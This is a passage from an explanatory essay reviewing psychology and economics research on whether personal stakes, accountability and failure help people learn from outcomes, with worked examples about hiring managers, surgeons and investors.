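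In the main experiment, described in their 2019 draft, people on Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs received points worth about $2 and spent them on any three of six goods. All six started at the same price. In every round, each good's price rose by 6% or fell by 5%. Each good had its own fixed chance of rising, which participants weren't told. Over 15 rounds, they watched all six prices and repeatedly estimated each good's chance of rising. They earned more if the goods they owned did well, and they could also earn a dollar for an accurate estimate, whether or not they owned the good.

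The goods looked identical at the start, so buyers could not tell which were better. A rise or fall was equally informative whether or not a person owned the good. Someone who used the evidence correctly would therefore give the same estimate for an owned good and an unowned one with the same record.

Hartzmark and colleagues compared people's estimates with a Bayesian benchmark, which is the estimate that probability theory recommends for someone with a given starting belief and given evidence. The formula is:

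estimate = (2.62 + number of rises) / (5.24 + number of rises and falls)

It treats a person as if she had already seen 2.62 rises and 2.62 falls before the experiment began. This keeps her from concluding too much from a few observations, such as deciding after a single rise that the good always goes up.

| Rises so far | Falls so far | Calculation | Estimated chance of a rise |
|---|---|---|---|
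| 0 | 0 | 2.62 / 5.24 | 50% |
| 1 | 0 | 3.62 / 6.24 | 58% |
| 4 | 1 | 6.62 / 10.24 | 65% |
| 1 | 4 | 3.62 / 10.24 | 35% |
| 10 | 5 | 12.62 / 20.24 | 62% |

The order of the rises and falls makes no difference. The correct learning rate in the rule for updating estimates falls from 1/6.24, or 0.16, at the start to 1/20.24, or 0.05, by the last round, because each new result should matter less as evidence builds up.

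For goods they didn't own, people's estimates were close to this benchmark. For goods they owned, they reacted about 20% too strongly. An owner whose good had risen four times and fallen once might put its chance of rising at 68% rather than 65%. If it had risen once and fallen four times, the owner might say 32% rather than 35%. Owners also gave too much weight to the latest result, even though the screen showed the full count of rises and falls.

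These errors are small, but the stake was only about $2. The figure of 2.62 came partly from participants' own estimates in the first two rounds, so we would expect the benchmark to roughly fit their behavior. Hartzmark and colleagues tried other starting beliefs and got similar results. The difference between owned and unowned goods doesn't depend on the benchmark, because no single starting belief could explain why a person reads the same record in two ways. The researchers excluded 188 of the 598 people who finished, mainly because their estimates didn't follow the prices. With those people included, the pattern was similar but noisier.

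The effect came from owning the goods rather than choosing them. When the researchers handed out three goods at random, people overreacted in the same way. These owners became too hopeful after rises and too gloomy after falls, whereas Chambon and Palminteri's participants favored good news.

To find out why, Hartzmark and colleagues ran a version in which people again bought three goods but estimated the chances only for the three they didn't own, and could earn a bonus only for those estimates. This gave them a reason to watch the unowned goods closely. They now overreacted to news about these goods, much as owners had in the main experiment. Ownership therefore seems to distort people's estimates by drawing their attention to the latest news. (The change also left people with three estimates to make instead of six, which may have helped them concentrate.)

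This is a problem for the argument that having something to lose helps people learn by making them concentrate. Participants did concentrate on what they owned, and it made them less accurate. They were already learning at about the right rate from the goods they didn't own, so a higher rate could only make them less accurate. The result might differ in a setting that changes over time. If the quality of a good could suddenly drop, reacting quickly to bad news would be an advantage.

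A second experiment used portable phone chargers and real customer ratings from Amazon. Before seeing the ratings, people who owned a charger wanted an average of $34 for it, while those who didn't own one would pay $29. Very good ratings roughly doubled that gap, and bad ones eliminated it. Chicago Booth's *People Overreact to News about Stocks (and Other Things) They Own* describes a similar pattern in surveys of American consumers from 2002 to 2019. Stock owners became more optimistic than non-owners after the market rose and more pessimistic after it fell. The surveys are weaker evidence, since people who expect recent trends to continue may be more likely to buy stocks.

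### Do people trust their own results too much?

A stake can also affect whose results people learn from. In *The tree of experience in the forest of information* (Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues, 2008), 72 students in Sweden played a game in groups of four. Each player picked a number from 1 to 7. If everyone picked 7, each earned 130 crowns, or about $16. A player who picked 7 when somebody else picked 1 earned only 10 crowns, while picking 1 guaranteed 70. To choose well, a player had to predict the lowest number anyone else in the group would pick.

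Twelve people played at a time, in three groups of four. After every round, all twelve saw what everyone had picked, and the computer shuffled them into new groups. A player was equally likely to be grouped next with any of the other eleven, so she should have given each person's choice the same weight, whether she had just played with them or only watched them. Instead, players responded about twice as strongly to the choices of their own group as to those of the other groups.

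Simonsohn and colleagues ran two more experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Players again changed partners every round and saw what everyone had done. Only their own partner's last move had a detectable effect on what they did next, even though they had noticed the other players' moves. In one experiment they could accurately recall how many of the other players had betrayed their partners, and in the other they wrote down every player's move after each round.

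The number game is better evidence about judgment because players mainly had to predict what others would do, so anger is less likely to explain their choices. In the other game, someone whose partner has just betrayed her may betray the next one out of anger, even if she knows that most people cooperate. Neither game fully separates the effect of having a stake from the effect of taking part, because the people whose choices affected a player's earnings were also the people she had played with.

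The results suggest that attention isn't the whole explanation. Players who wrote down other people's results had looked at them, but still didn't use them. If managers behave like this, a company can't solve the problem just by circulating its hiring records. A manager might read that 40 of the last 50 career changers the firm hired did well, remember the figure, and still reject the next applicant who is changing careers because the last two she hired herself left within a year.

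A personal loss doesn't always have a special effect, though. Simonsohn and colleagues' review of earlier research describes a 2004 experiment by Andreas Olsson and Elizabeth Phelps. Some people received uncomfortable electric shocks after seeing a certain picture, and others watched someone else receive them. When the picture appeared again, people who had only watched sweated almost as much as those who had felt the shocks, and the difference could easily have been due to chance. Outside the laboratory, people who have lived through a natural disaster prepare better for the next one, but there is no evidence that having a car accident makes people more likely to wear a seat belt.

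### Does higher pay reduce mistakes?

Economists have often argued that people would stop making the errors psychologists find in experiments if enough money depended on the answer. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested this in *Cognitive Biases* with 1,236 university students in Nairobi, where a research budget goes further than in the United States. They randomly offered some students about $1.30 for a correct answer and others about $130, more than the typical student's monthly income.

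In one question, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 shillings more than the ball. The ball costs 5 shillings, but most people first think it costs 10. Another question asked how likely it is that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer. Out of 1,000 women her age, ten have breast cancer, and eight of those ten test positive. About 95 of the 990 women without it also test positive, so her chance of having cancer is 8 / (8 + 95), or about 8%. Most people guess far too high because they ignore how rare the disease is. A third type of question asked which cards a student would have to turn over to check whether a rule was true.

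| Type of question | Correct answers for $1.30 | Correct answers for $130 |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting a tempting first answer | 38% | 48% |
| Allowing for rarity, stated as percentages | 11% | 8% |
| Allowing for rarity, stated as numbers of people | 25% | 33% |
| Checking a rule about colored cards | 19% | 14% |
| Checking a rule about the drinking age | 59% | 62% |

The students with more at stake tried harder, taking about 40% longer to answer, but only the improvement on the first type of question was statistically significant. An irrelevant number pulled students' estimates toward it just as strongly when they could earn $130. A group of 68 economists and Harvard students had predicted that raising pay from standard to high would improve performance by about 25% on average.

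Enke and colleagues think that most of these problems require the right approach, which extra effort doesn't provide. A student who doesn't know that the rarity of a disease matters can spend five more minutes on the mammogram problem and still get the same wrong answer. Across all the questions, each extra minute was associated with only about a one-percentage-point higher chance of a correct answer. The bat and ball question is different because a student can catch the mistake by checking the sum.

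This agrees with older research. Enke and colleagues quote the economist Colin Camerer and the psychologist Robin Hogarth, who concluded from a 1999 survey of experiments that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives". In 2009, the psychologist Dan Ariely and his colleagues found that very large rewards can even make people do worse at games that test memory, creativity and motor skill.

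The Nairobi experiment measured how well students answered, not whether they learned. The students had two paid questions and no chance to go away and study. The Israeli traders had several weeks and internet access, which may be why having a stake helped them. More effort helps people who can use it to find out what they are missing. For instance, the forecasters who took 45 minutes of probability training learned to ask how often similar things had happened before, which is close to what most of the Nairobi students failed to do. A manager whose large bonus depends on her next hire will probably prepare longer for the interview, but unless she looks up which questions predict performance, she may only ask more questions of the same kind.

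None of these participants could lose their own money. The researchers supplied the shares, points and bonuses, so at worst participants went home with less than they might have had. Fear of a serious loss might teach something that a missed bonus doesn't. These experiments didn't test that, and it would be unethical to impose such losses on people at random.

### Having to answer to other people

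At work, people often risk their reputation rather than money, because somebody will ask them to justify what they did. Psychologists call this accountability. *Intelligence Analysis* (National Academies, 2011) breaks accountability down into who must answer to whom, for what, under what rules and with what consequences, and the effect on judgment depends on all of these.

In a 1999 review of research on accountability, the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that it makes people think more carefully and self-critically mainly under certain conditions. People must know before they form an opinion that they will need to explain it, and they must not know their audience's views. The audience must be well informed, interested in both accuracy and how people reached their conclusions, and entitled to ask. People who know their boss's opinion tend to adopt it. Those who have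 already committed themselves look for ways to defend the decision, which can include putting more money into a failing project. Tetlock told the journalist Julie Beck (2017) that accountability almost always changes how people decide, but not always for the better.

Careful thinking can also make judgment worse. In a 1989 experiment by Tetlock and Richard Boettger, people predicted students' grades from a mixture of useful and irrelevant details. Those who expected to justify their predictions gave the irrelevant details more weight, apparently because they were trying to take everything into account.

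Much of this research favored process accountability (answering for how one decided) over outcome accountability (answering for how things turned out). People who expect to be judged by results may become anxious and defensive, and they can't do much about bad luck. Most of the experiments were short, but in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) followed more than a thousand forecasters over a ten-month tournament. They randomly assigned the forecasters to answer for their reasoning, their accuracy, both, or neither.

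Forecasters who were held accountable did better than those who weren't. Those accountable for their accuracy also did better than those accountable only for their reasoning, and their lead grew over time. This is some of the best evidence that a stake in outcomes can improve judgment. The forecasters made many predictions on questions that had clear answers within months, so good and bad luck had time to even out. They could also notice when a recommended method wasn't working and drop it. A manager who makes three hires a year gets much less feedback to learn from.

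Process accountability had a different benefit. Forecasters who had to answer for their reasoning were better at sharing what they knew, which made observers more accurate. Those who answered for both reasoning and accuracy shared more than those who answered only for accuracy, and forecast better than those who answered only for reasoning. A company that wants people to learn from each other's decisions therefore has a reason to ask for the reasoning as well as the result.

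Each kind of accountability also encourages its own mistakes. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers (2017), in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms*, found that people who had to answer for their process stuck too closely to the rules, and people who had to answer for outcomes strayed too far from them. Suppose a company tells its managers to ask every candidate the same questions. A manager who must show she followed the procedure may keep using a question long after it has become useless. If the company judges her only by how her hires perform, she may abandon a sound procedure after two bad hires.

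The trouble gets worse when people face blame for single outcomes. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes how politicians blame intelligence analysts both for missing threats and for raising false alarms, even when nobody could have predicted the event. Critics said that American analysts failed to connect the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and that they saw weapons that didn't exist before the invasion of Iraq. An analyst who wants to avoid the most recent criticism will raise her estimates after a missed attack and lower them after a false alarm, even if the danger hasn't changed. Tetlock and Mellers recommend that the political parties agree on measures of accuracy in advance, so that neither can dismiss an estimate as political.

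## Do people learn from their own failures?

Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2022) reviewed the research and concluded that people usually learn less from failing than from succeeding. People can also react to a failure without learning much from it, as when an intelligence analyst raises her estimates because politicians blamed her for missing an attack. Many people nonetheless think that we learn most from failure. Steve Jobs wanted people to collect scar tissue from their mistakes, and the review cites US Chief Justice John Roberts, who wished a class of graduates bad luck so that they would have something to learn from.

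### The Facing Failure game

Their main evidence comes from a game that they describe in *Not Learning From Failure* (2019), which reports five studies with 1,674 people. One version goes like this:

1. The player sees two symbols from an invented script and guesses which one stands for an animal.
2. The computer tells her that she was right or that she was wrong. It picks the message at random, which it can do because the symbols have no real meaning.
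3. After a few such questions, she sees the same pairs again and has to say which symbol stands for a non-living object. Correct answers earn a bonus.

With only two symbols, either message reveals the full answer. A player who chose the left symbol and is told she was wrong can infer that the symbol on the right is the animal and the one on the left is the object. Someone who learned nothing and guessed would get half the retest right on average.

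Players who were told that their answers were wrong did worse on the retest than players who were told that theirs were right. More than 300 American telemarketers played a version about customer service, with questions such as whether poor service costs US companies about $60 billion or $90 billion a year. On the retest, they showed no sign of having learned from their wrong answers. Players learned less from failure than from success even when they could earn a bonus ten times their payment for taking part.

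Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach think failure hurts people's pride, so they stop paying attention. In one study, people who were told they were wrong had more trouble remembering their own answers than people who got no feedback. Some of them may have confused their answer with the correct one, which they had just worked out. In another study, players who failed reported lower self-esteem, which helped explain their lower scores.

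In the last study, half the participants watched someone else play. They learned as much from the player's failures as from the player's successes, while the players learned less from their own failures than from their own successes. If this is right, a manager's colleagues could learn more from her worst hire than she does.

### Do losses and explanations help?

When people fail at work, they often have something to lose, and somebody often tells them what they should have done. Keith, Horvath and colleagues (2021), in *Failure to Learn From Failure is Mitigated by Loss-Framing*, suspected that the game leaves out both. They ran two experiments with 260 people each, using the invented script.

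In the first experiment, some people could earn 50 cents for each correct answer on the retest, on top of 50 cents for taking part. Others started with $2 and lost 50 cents for each wrong answer. The retest had three questions, so both schemes paid the same for the same score. In the second, some people saw the correct answer after each guess, and others were told only whether they were right.

| Condition | Retest score after "wrong" | Retest score after "right" |
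|---|---|---|
| Earned money for correct answers | 52% | 88% |
| Lost money for wrong answers | 70% | 79% |
| Heard only right or wrong | 62% | 86% |
| Also saw the correct answer | 75% | 85% |

When the payment was described as a loss, the gap between learning from success and learning from failure shrank from 37 points to 9. About a third of that change came from people doing worse after success, so the threat of losing money didn't only improve learning. The evidence that showing the correct answer narrowed the gap is weaker, because a direct test just missed the usual standard for significance. The remaining gaps of 9 and 10 points could be chance, but the experiments were too small to rule out a real difference. People didn't learn more from failure than from success in either experiment.

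### Learning less, or sticking with a first guess?

The *Commentary on Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach (2019)* raises the more basic objection that players can appear to have learned from success when they have learned nothing. Suppose a player guesses that the left symbol is the animal and ignores the feedback. On the retest, she will probably stay consistent and say that the right symbol is the object. The game counts this answer as correct if the computer told her the first guess was right, and as incorrect if it told her the guess was wrong.

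This habit could produce the whole gap. If 40% of players learn the answer whichever message they get, and 80% of the others stick with their first guess, the group would score 40% + 0.8 × 60% = 88% after success and 40% + 0.2 × 60% = 52% after failure. These match the scores in the first row of the table, even though people in this example learn equally from success and failure. The commentary also describes an experiment that reproduced the effect without giving people any feedback.

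In their *Reply to "A Tendency to Answer Consistently"*, Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach accept that consistency explains the results of some games, but deny that it explains those of their original one. They argue that it could do so only if players believed they should stand by their first intuition even after learning something new. The observers' results can't settle this. Observers have no first guess to stick with, so both explanations predict that they will do equally well after another person's failures and successes. People clearly score lower after failing at this game, but it's less clear that they learn less.

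*Learning from failure* (Gok and Fyfe, 2024) reports six further experiments, with 1,306 people, which suggest that an explanation after failure might help. People did worse after failure whether they expected the task to be easy or hard, and it made little difference whether the feedback was about "your answer" or "the answer". But the disadvantage disappeared when the task followed a rule and the researchers briefly explained the rule after the feedback. In some conditions, people who had failed then learned new material better than people who had succeeded. This fits Kapur's finding that students often benefit from failing at a problem if a teacher then explains it.

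Guessing the meaning of a made-up symbol takes no judgment, and a wrong guess is hardly a failure. Keith and colleagues point out that real mistakes often come with a feeling of "I should have known better", which players of this game had no reason to feel. A manager who was sure about a candidate and turns out to be wrong may be more curious about the reason than these players were, or more inclined to protect her pride.

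### Surgeons whose patients died

*Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* (KC, Staats and Gino, 2013) studied 71 heart surgeons in Massachusetts who were learning to do bypass operations without stopping the heart. The surgeons performed more than 6,500 of these operations between 1999 and 2009, and about 3% ended in failure, with the patient dying in hospital.

The researchers fitted an equation of roughly this form:

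log-odds of death = patient's risk + surgeon + hospital + date + a × own past successes + b × own past deaths + c × colleagues' past successes + d × colleagues' past deaths

The odds of death are the chance of dying divided by the chance of surviving. The term for the surgeon absorbs lasting differences in skill, so the equation mainly compares each surgeon with the same surgeon at other times. Colleagues are the other heart surgeons at the same hospital. Converted from the published coefficients, the results are:

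| One more past case | Change in the odds that the next patient dies |
|---|---|
| Own patient survived | 0.7% lower |
| Own patient died | 19% higher |
| Colleague's patient survived | No clear change |
| Colleague's patient died | 3.5% lower |

Surgeons did better after their own successes and their colleagues' failures, and worse after their own failures. Practice still helped overall because about 32 patients survived for every one who died. Together, 32 successes and one death would lower a later patient's odds of dying by about 6%.

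A surgeon's own failures also seemed to do less harm as successes accumulated. But the researchers estimated that another death would predict worse results until a surgeon had completed about 276 successful operations. The surgeons averaged about 92 operations each during the ten years.

KC and colleagues explain the pattern with attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events. People tend to blame their own failures on circumstances and other people's on mistakes. A surgeon who decides that her patient was too sick to save has no reason to operate differently next time, but a colleague may decide that she made an error and take care to avoid it.

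The records can't show what the surgeons thought, though. A surgeon with failing eyesight would also lose more patients over time, even without drawing the wrong lessons from earlier deaths. KC and colleagues checked whether surgeons with more past deaths went on to treat sicker patients and found no sign of it, but could check only the risks that hospitals recorded. The result for colleagues' deaths is also weak, since it is statistically significant only at the 10% level, the lenient standard that Merlo and Schotter used. And nobody knows how much the surgeons knew about each other's cases.

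### Can readers trust the surgery data?

Francesca Gino, one of the three researchers, was once a prominent behavioral scientist. On the blog Data Colada, Uri, Joe and Leif (2023) presented evidence that someone had tampered with the data in four other papers she co-authored. Journals have since retracted all four. Gino sued the bloggers and Harvard.

The surgery study isn't one of the four, and the journal's page for *Learning from My Success and from Others' Failure* showed no retraction notice in July 2026. Some of Gino's co-authors set up a project called Many Co-Authors to record where the data in her papers came from. Both of her co-authors on the surgery paper responded, and according to Many Co-Authors, Gino collected none of its data. This is fairly reassuring, but the organizers say they haven't vetted the answers, so the listing isn't an independent check of the data.

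Lee and Park (2024), in *Giving up learning from failures*, followed 307 heart surgeons in California who did bypass operations between 2003 and 2018. Surgeons' results improved after their first failures, but worsened once they had more than a certain number. Park (2023), in *Essays on Organizational Learning Processes and Outcomes in Healthcare*, suggests that every death gives a surgeon more to learn from but also makes her less motivated to learn, because of shame, fear and the temptation to blame bad luck. The turning point came later for surgeons with elite training, certified expertise or a specialty in patient care.

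A surgeon's first few patient deaths predicted worse results in the Massachusetts study and better results in the California study. The Massachusetts surgeons were learning a new technique, which may explain some of the difference. In both studies, a long run of failures was associated with worse performance. Davis notes in *Tepper School Study Finds Not All Failures Lead to Learning* that some of the California deaths were beyond the surgeons' control, and that a patient's death probably provokes stronger emotions than failures in most other jobs.

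### Putting more money into a failing choice

Many business failures unfold slowly enough for the person responsible to change course, whereas a surgeon can't reverse a death. But people sometimes put more money or effort into a choice because it is going badly and they made it, which psychologists call escalation of commitment.

In Barry Staw's 1976 experiment, *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, business students played an executive funding research at a company with two divisions. Some students chose which division got the money first, and others were told that an earlier executive had chosen. All of them then learned how that division had done and decided how much more money to give it. When it had done badly, students who had chosen it themselves gave it more than students who had inherited the choice.

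Staw's explanation was that people want to justify their earlier decision. But students who picked a division presumably thought it was the better one, while many of those who inherited the choice would have picked the other. One bad result shouldn't make these two groups agree, so the first group could reasonably invest more even if they felt no need to justify their decision.

Later researchers have examined whether the bias affects which information people look for or how they interpret it. In one series of experiments, people responsible for a failing choice looked for much the same information as people who had inherited it, and didn't favor information that supported investing again. But in the two experiments that examined interpretation, those responsible read the information as more favorable to investing. This resembles choice-confirmation bias, in which people give more weight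 to good news about options they chose freely. Giving a manager more data about her struggling hire may therefore not help if she interprets it herself.

The size of the responsibility effect is uncertain. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports only partial support for Staw's result. *Cleaning Up the Big Muddy* (Sleesman, Conlon and colleagues, 2012) is a meta-analysis of decades of research on what makes people escalate. Responsibility is only one possible cause, along with the money already spent and how close a project is to completion. A separate meta-analysis of 98 results found clear evidence that money already spent affects decisions, though the size of the effect depends on the kind of decision. So a manager may keep paying to train a failing hire because she chose him, because she has already spent $20,000, or because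 the course ends next month. Handing the decision to a colleague would remove only the first of these reasons.

### When does a failure teach something?

People seem to learn more from a failure when they can find out what they should have done. Gok and Fyfe's participants got an explanation of the rule, and some of Keith's participants saw the correct answer. A manager whose hire has failed may get neither, and if nobody helps her work out what went wrong, she will be tempted to accept the most comfortable explanation.

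People who feel secure in what they are doing also cope better with bad news. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach describe an experiment in which students got negative feedback about their recycling habits. Members of an environmental club became more likely to donate to environmental causes, while the average student gave less. This fits the finding that highly trained surgeons kept learning for longer. Together, these results suggest that beginners may be the least able to learn from their mistakes, even though they have the most to learn. They could start by learning from other people's failures, or from small failures of their own that somebody explains to them.

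In a 2015 study that Park cites, entrepreneurs whose companies had failed tended to blame conditions in the industry and start their next company in a different one, where much of what they had learned would be less useful. Leaving can be good judgment, since some industries really are hopeless. But an entrepreneur who always blames the industry will never find out whether she contributed to the failures herself.

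People can make a failure less threatening by thinking about it as an outsider would. Eskreis-Winkler and Fishbach suggest, for example, that someone named Ethan ask "Why did Ethan fail?" instead of "Why did I fail?" An after-action review, in which a group discusses what it intended, what happened and why, brings in actual outsiders. It also prompts people to consider what they could have done differently, which they seldom do on their own. In one study, only 18% of college students did so when asked how satisfied they were with a task they had just finished.

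Imagining how a result could have been better can improve performance. People who did this after working on anagrams did better on the next set. But it can also mislead them, as it did in experiments based on the Monty Hall problem. In this puzzle, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens an empty one from the other two. The contestant can then switch to the remaining door, which wins two times in three. People who thought about how they might have won were less likely to learn that they should switch. A contestant who switches and loses can easily see that she would have won by staying, and may decide never to switch again.

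## When do outcomes teach the wrong lesson?

The game-show contestant who switches doors, loses, and decides never to switch again has drawn the wrong conclusion from a real result. This kind of mistake is much more common in some jobs than in others. Two psychologists who had taken opposite sides in a debate about expert intuition came to agree on why.

### Kahneman and Klein's two conditions

Gary Klein studied fire commanders, who often make good decisions without comparing options. Daniel Kahneman studied errors in intuitive judgment, including his own. In the 1950s he assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Results from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt just as sure about each new candidate.

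In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Kahneman and Klein describe skilled intuition as a kind of recognition. A commander notices signs that he has learned to associate with a collapsing building, and orders his crew out. They argue that people can develop this skill only under two conditions:

1. The environment is valid, meaning that cues people could notice reliably predict what will happen.
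2. People have an adequate opportunity to learn those cues, through long practice with quick and clear feedback.

Nurses in newborn intensive care units meet both conditions. Researchers found that some of these nurses could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, though at first they couldn't explain how. The researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the cues they were using, including some not yet in the medical literature. One of the researchers later confirmed the findings with a colleague at a different hospital, and the two wrote a training program for new nurses. Other people could then learn from instruction at least some of the cues that these nurses had learned from experience.

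A valid environment can still involve a lot of luck. A good poker player loses many hands, but her bets pay off over time because she can use the cards and the other players' behavior to estimate her chances. By contrast, if investors could use public information to predict the price of a single company's shares, others would already have acted on it and moved the price. Someone could therefore trade shares for thirty years without getting any better at predicting their prices.

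The second condition can also fail by itself. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper whose steel has lost its heat shielding. There may be signs of what is about to happen, but the firefighters have never had a chance to learn them.

People can't use their confidence to tell whether they have met these conditions, because a lucky guess feels the same as a skilled judgment. Being good at one part of a job can also make people overconfident about other parts. Kahneman and Klein say that a financial analyst may be skilled at judging whether a company will do well commercially but not at judging whether its shares are underpriced. Similarly, a hiring manager might become good at predicting who will get through the first month, because she finds out quickly and often whether she was right. She might then trust herself too much when predicting who will make a good director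 in ten years.

Owning the outcome may help people recognize these limits. The experts Klein studied seemed less prone to overconfidence, and the paper suggests this is partly because their mistakes could hurt them. People in fields with standard methods, clear feedback and direct consequences for error seem to know when to ask someone else. This supports Taleb's argument, but these fields have clear feedback as well as consequences, so we can't tell how much the consequences matter. Having a stake also doesn't make an environment valid. A trader who risks her own savings still has no reliable cues for learning to predict tomorrow's share price.

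### Kind and wicked environments

The psychologist Robin Hogarth made a similar distinction in 2001, and *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) develops it further. In a kind environment, people get plenty of accurate feedback that connects outcomes to the right decisions, while in a wicked one the feedback is poor, misleading or missing.

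Hogarth's main example is a doctor in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for detecting typhoid before other symptoms appeared. He felt each patient's tongue and predicted who would fall ill, and he was always right, because his unwashed hands carried the disease from one patient to the next. He made the judgments himself, saw how they turned out, and had a reputation to protect, but because his predictions kept coming true, more experience could only have made him more confident.

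Hogarth and colleagues distinguish kind environments from wicked ones by comparing the cases someone has learned from with the cases she now has to judge. A manager who uses a test to choose among job applicants is in a kind environment if past and present applicants differ only by chance. Her environment is wicked if she has never seen how low scorers perform because she always rejects them, or if the best applicants have stopped applying without her noticing. It is also wicked if the people she hires do well because the company gives them excellent mentors.

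In a kind environment, errors caused by chance tend to shrink as the manager sees more cases, but the errors in a wicked environment are systematic and might not shrink even after a thousand more. Hiring could therefore be mostly luck and still count as kind in this scheme, although the manager might not see as many cases as she needs in her lifetime.

### How many outcomes would it take?

Suppose that half of all applicants would do well, and that a manager thinks she can pick good ones 60% of the time. She wants to check this against her record. Statisticians usually set two requirements for such a test. If she is really no better than 50%, she should have only a 5% chance of finding a difference. If she really does pick well 60% of the time, she should have an 80% chance of detecting it. The number of hires she needs is approximately:

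n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal curve and correspond to the two requirements. The square roots measure how much single outcomes vary by luck. The top of the fraction is 0.98 + 0.41 = 1.39, so n is about 13.9², or 194 hires. At four hires a year, she would need about 48 years.

| True success rate | Outcomes needed to tell it from 50% | Years at four a year |
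|---|---|---|
| 55% | About 780 | 195 |
| 60% | 194 | 48 |
| 70% | 47 | 12 |
| 80% | 20 | 5 |

People can therefore learn about large differences from their own results, but not about small ones. The table also understates the difficulty, because it assumes the manager already knows that the rate to beat is 50%. If she were comparing two ways of interviewing and had to learn both success rates from her own hires, she would need nearly 390 hires with each method to tell 60% from 50%.

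She could reasonably act on weaker evidence than this. If her true success rate is 60%, there is an 80% chance that most of her first 17 hires will do well. But a manager with no skill has a 50% chance of the same record, so it does little to distinguish the two. A single year's results are even less informative. A manager with no skill has a 31% chance that at least three of her four hires will do well, and a manager with a 60% success rate has an 18% chance that at most one will.

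The manager sees no more outcomes by making the decisions herself than a colleague sees by watching. She would do much better to combine her records with other people's. Fifty managers who interview the same way and each make four hires a year would have 200 outcomes after one year.

### Share lotteries in India

Having a stake seems to make people respond more to luck. The best evidence comes from India, where companies selling shares to the public for the first time sometimes receive far more applications than they can fill. If dividing the shares in proportion to demand would give applicants less than the minimum allotment, the rules require a lottery. *Learning from Noise* (Anagol, Balasubramaniam and Ramadorai, 2019) uses records from 54 of these share sales between 2007 and 2012. About 469,000 accounts won shares and 1.09 million did not.

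Everyone in the lottery had applied for the shares, and losers could look up the price as easily as winners. Because the draw was random, winning gave investors a stake but no evidence of their skill at choosing shares. The design resembles a yoked experiment with more than a million people in which only the stake differs.

Investors who won shares that then rose in price traded about 7.2% more in unrelated shares over the next six months than investors who lost the lottery. They also became more likely to enter further lotteries and moved more of their money into the same industry as the shares they had won. Investors who won shares that then fell did the opposite in each case.

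The money probably didn't cause this. The average gain was $62, while investors had to deposit about $1,750 to take part, and the effect also appeared among people with more than $10,000 in shares. Anagol and colleagues consider several explanations, including that a win makes people pay more attention to their investments, but conclude that the results fit best with investors mistaking luck for skill. Someone who thinks she has a talent for picking shares will trust her own ideas more and trade on them more often.

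The mistake shrank with repeated experience. After four or more past allotments, winning again no longer made investors more likely to apply for future sales, although it still made them trade somewhat more. They may have learned that a win meant nothing, or the people who kept entering may have understood the lottery better from the start. The number of past allotments mattered more than how long someone had been in the market, how much they traded or how much money they had. This suggests that if people learn to ignore luck, they learn it separately for each type of decision.

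This fits the laboratory finding that people react too strongly to news about goods they own. In the American survey that Hartzmark and colleagues analysed, stock owners' expectations followed recent market returns about twice as closely as non-owners' did. They had no good reason for this, since strong returns in that period tended, if anything, to be followed by weaker ones.

### When part of the result comes late

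A manager can judge a hiring decision by the new hire's performance in his first month and in his third year, but she sees the second result years after the first. In *Delayed reward information is underweighted in reinforcement learning with dispersed feedback*, Cotet, Poensgen and Krajbich (2026) tested whether people combine early and late results properly.

Participants repeatedly chose between two of six colors or patterns, each worth a different number of points. They saw some of their points right after choosing and the rest after their next choice. Both parts counted equally, and the researchers paid for all the points at the end of the session, so nobody had a reason to prefer early points. People only had to add two small numbers to choose well.

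In the experiment with colors, early points influenced people's choices 2.4 times as much as late ones, compared with 1.4 times as much with patterns. In the rule for updating estimates, the average learning rate with colors was 0.27 for early points and 0.14 for late ones. With patterns, the rates were 0.23 and 0.18.

The following pair of options, which leaves out the small random amounts that the researchers added, shows how this leads people astray:

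| | Early points | Late points | True total | Total if early points count 2.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 7 | 3 | 10 | 19.8 |
| Option B | 4 | 8 | 12 | 17.6 |

Option B is better, but someone who weighs early points this heavily will choose A. In the experiment with colors, people chose correctly 88% of the time when the better option also had the advantage in timing, but only 53% of the time, little better than guessing, when the worse option had it.

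Practice increased the bias. Over the session, people responded more to both the early and late points, but their response to the early points grew faster. Not everyone made the mistake. Across four experiments, a model that treated early and late points equally best described about a third of participants.

Cotet and colleagues thought a sense of control might cause the bias, since people feel more strongly that they caused a result when it is immediate. They had 57 other people watch an earlier participant's first 63 choices before making 42 of their own. These people still gave early points about 1.8 times as much weight as late ones. The bias may have been a little smaller than among those who chose from the start, but that depends on the method of analysis. Making the choices oneself therefore does little to help or harm learning from delayed results.

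Staying in the job is more useful, because someone who leaves may never see the late results. But the delay in this experiment lasted only one turn. A manager has a much harder task when she has to connect a resignation with an interview she held three years earlier, and she may have changed how she interviews several times since.

### The candidates nobody hired

Hogarth and the psychologist Hillel Einhorn pointed out in 1978 that some feedback never arrives, because people's own decisions prevent it, as happens with the candidates a manager rejects. Suppose that she has 100 applicants, 70 of whom would do well, and that her method for choosing 20 of them is useless. On average, the results would be:

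| | Would do well | Would do badly |
|---|---|---|
| Hired | 14 | 6 |
| Rejected | 56 | 24 |

The manager sees only the first row. Fourteen successes out of 20 looks like good judgment, and she may well credit her interviewing skill. She would have to see the second row to learn that the people she rejected were just as good. If the company also gives new employees excellent mentors, perhaps 16 of the 20 will do well, and her method will look even better.

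The same gap can make a good method look bad. If only 20 of the 100 applicants could do the job and 10 of her 20 hires succeed, she has done two and a half times as well as chance, but she sees only that half her hires failed.

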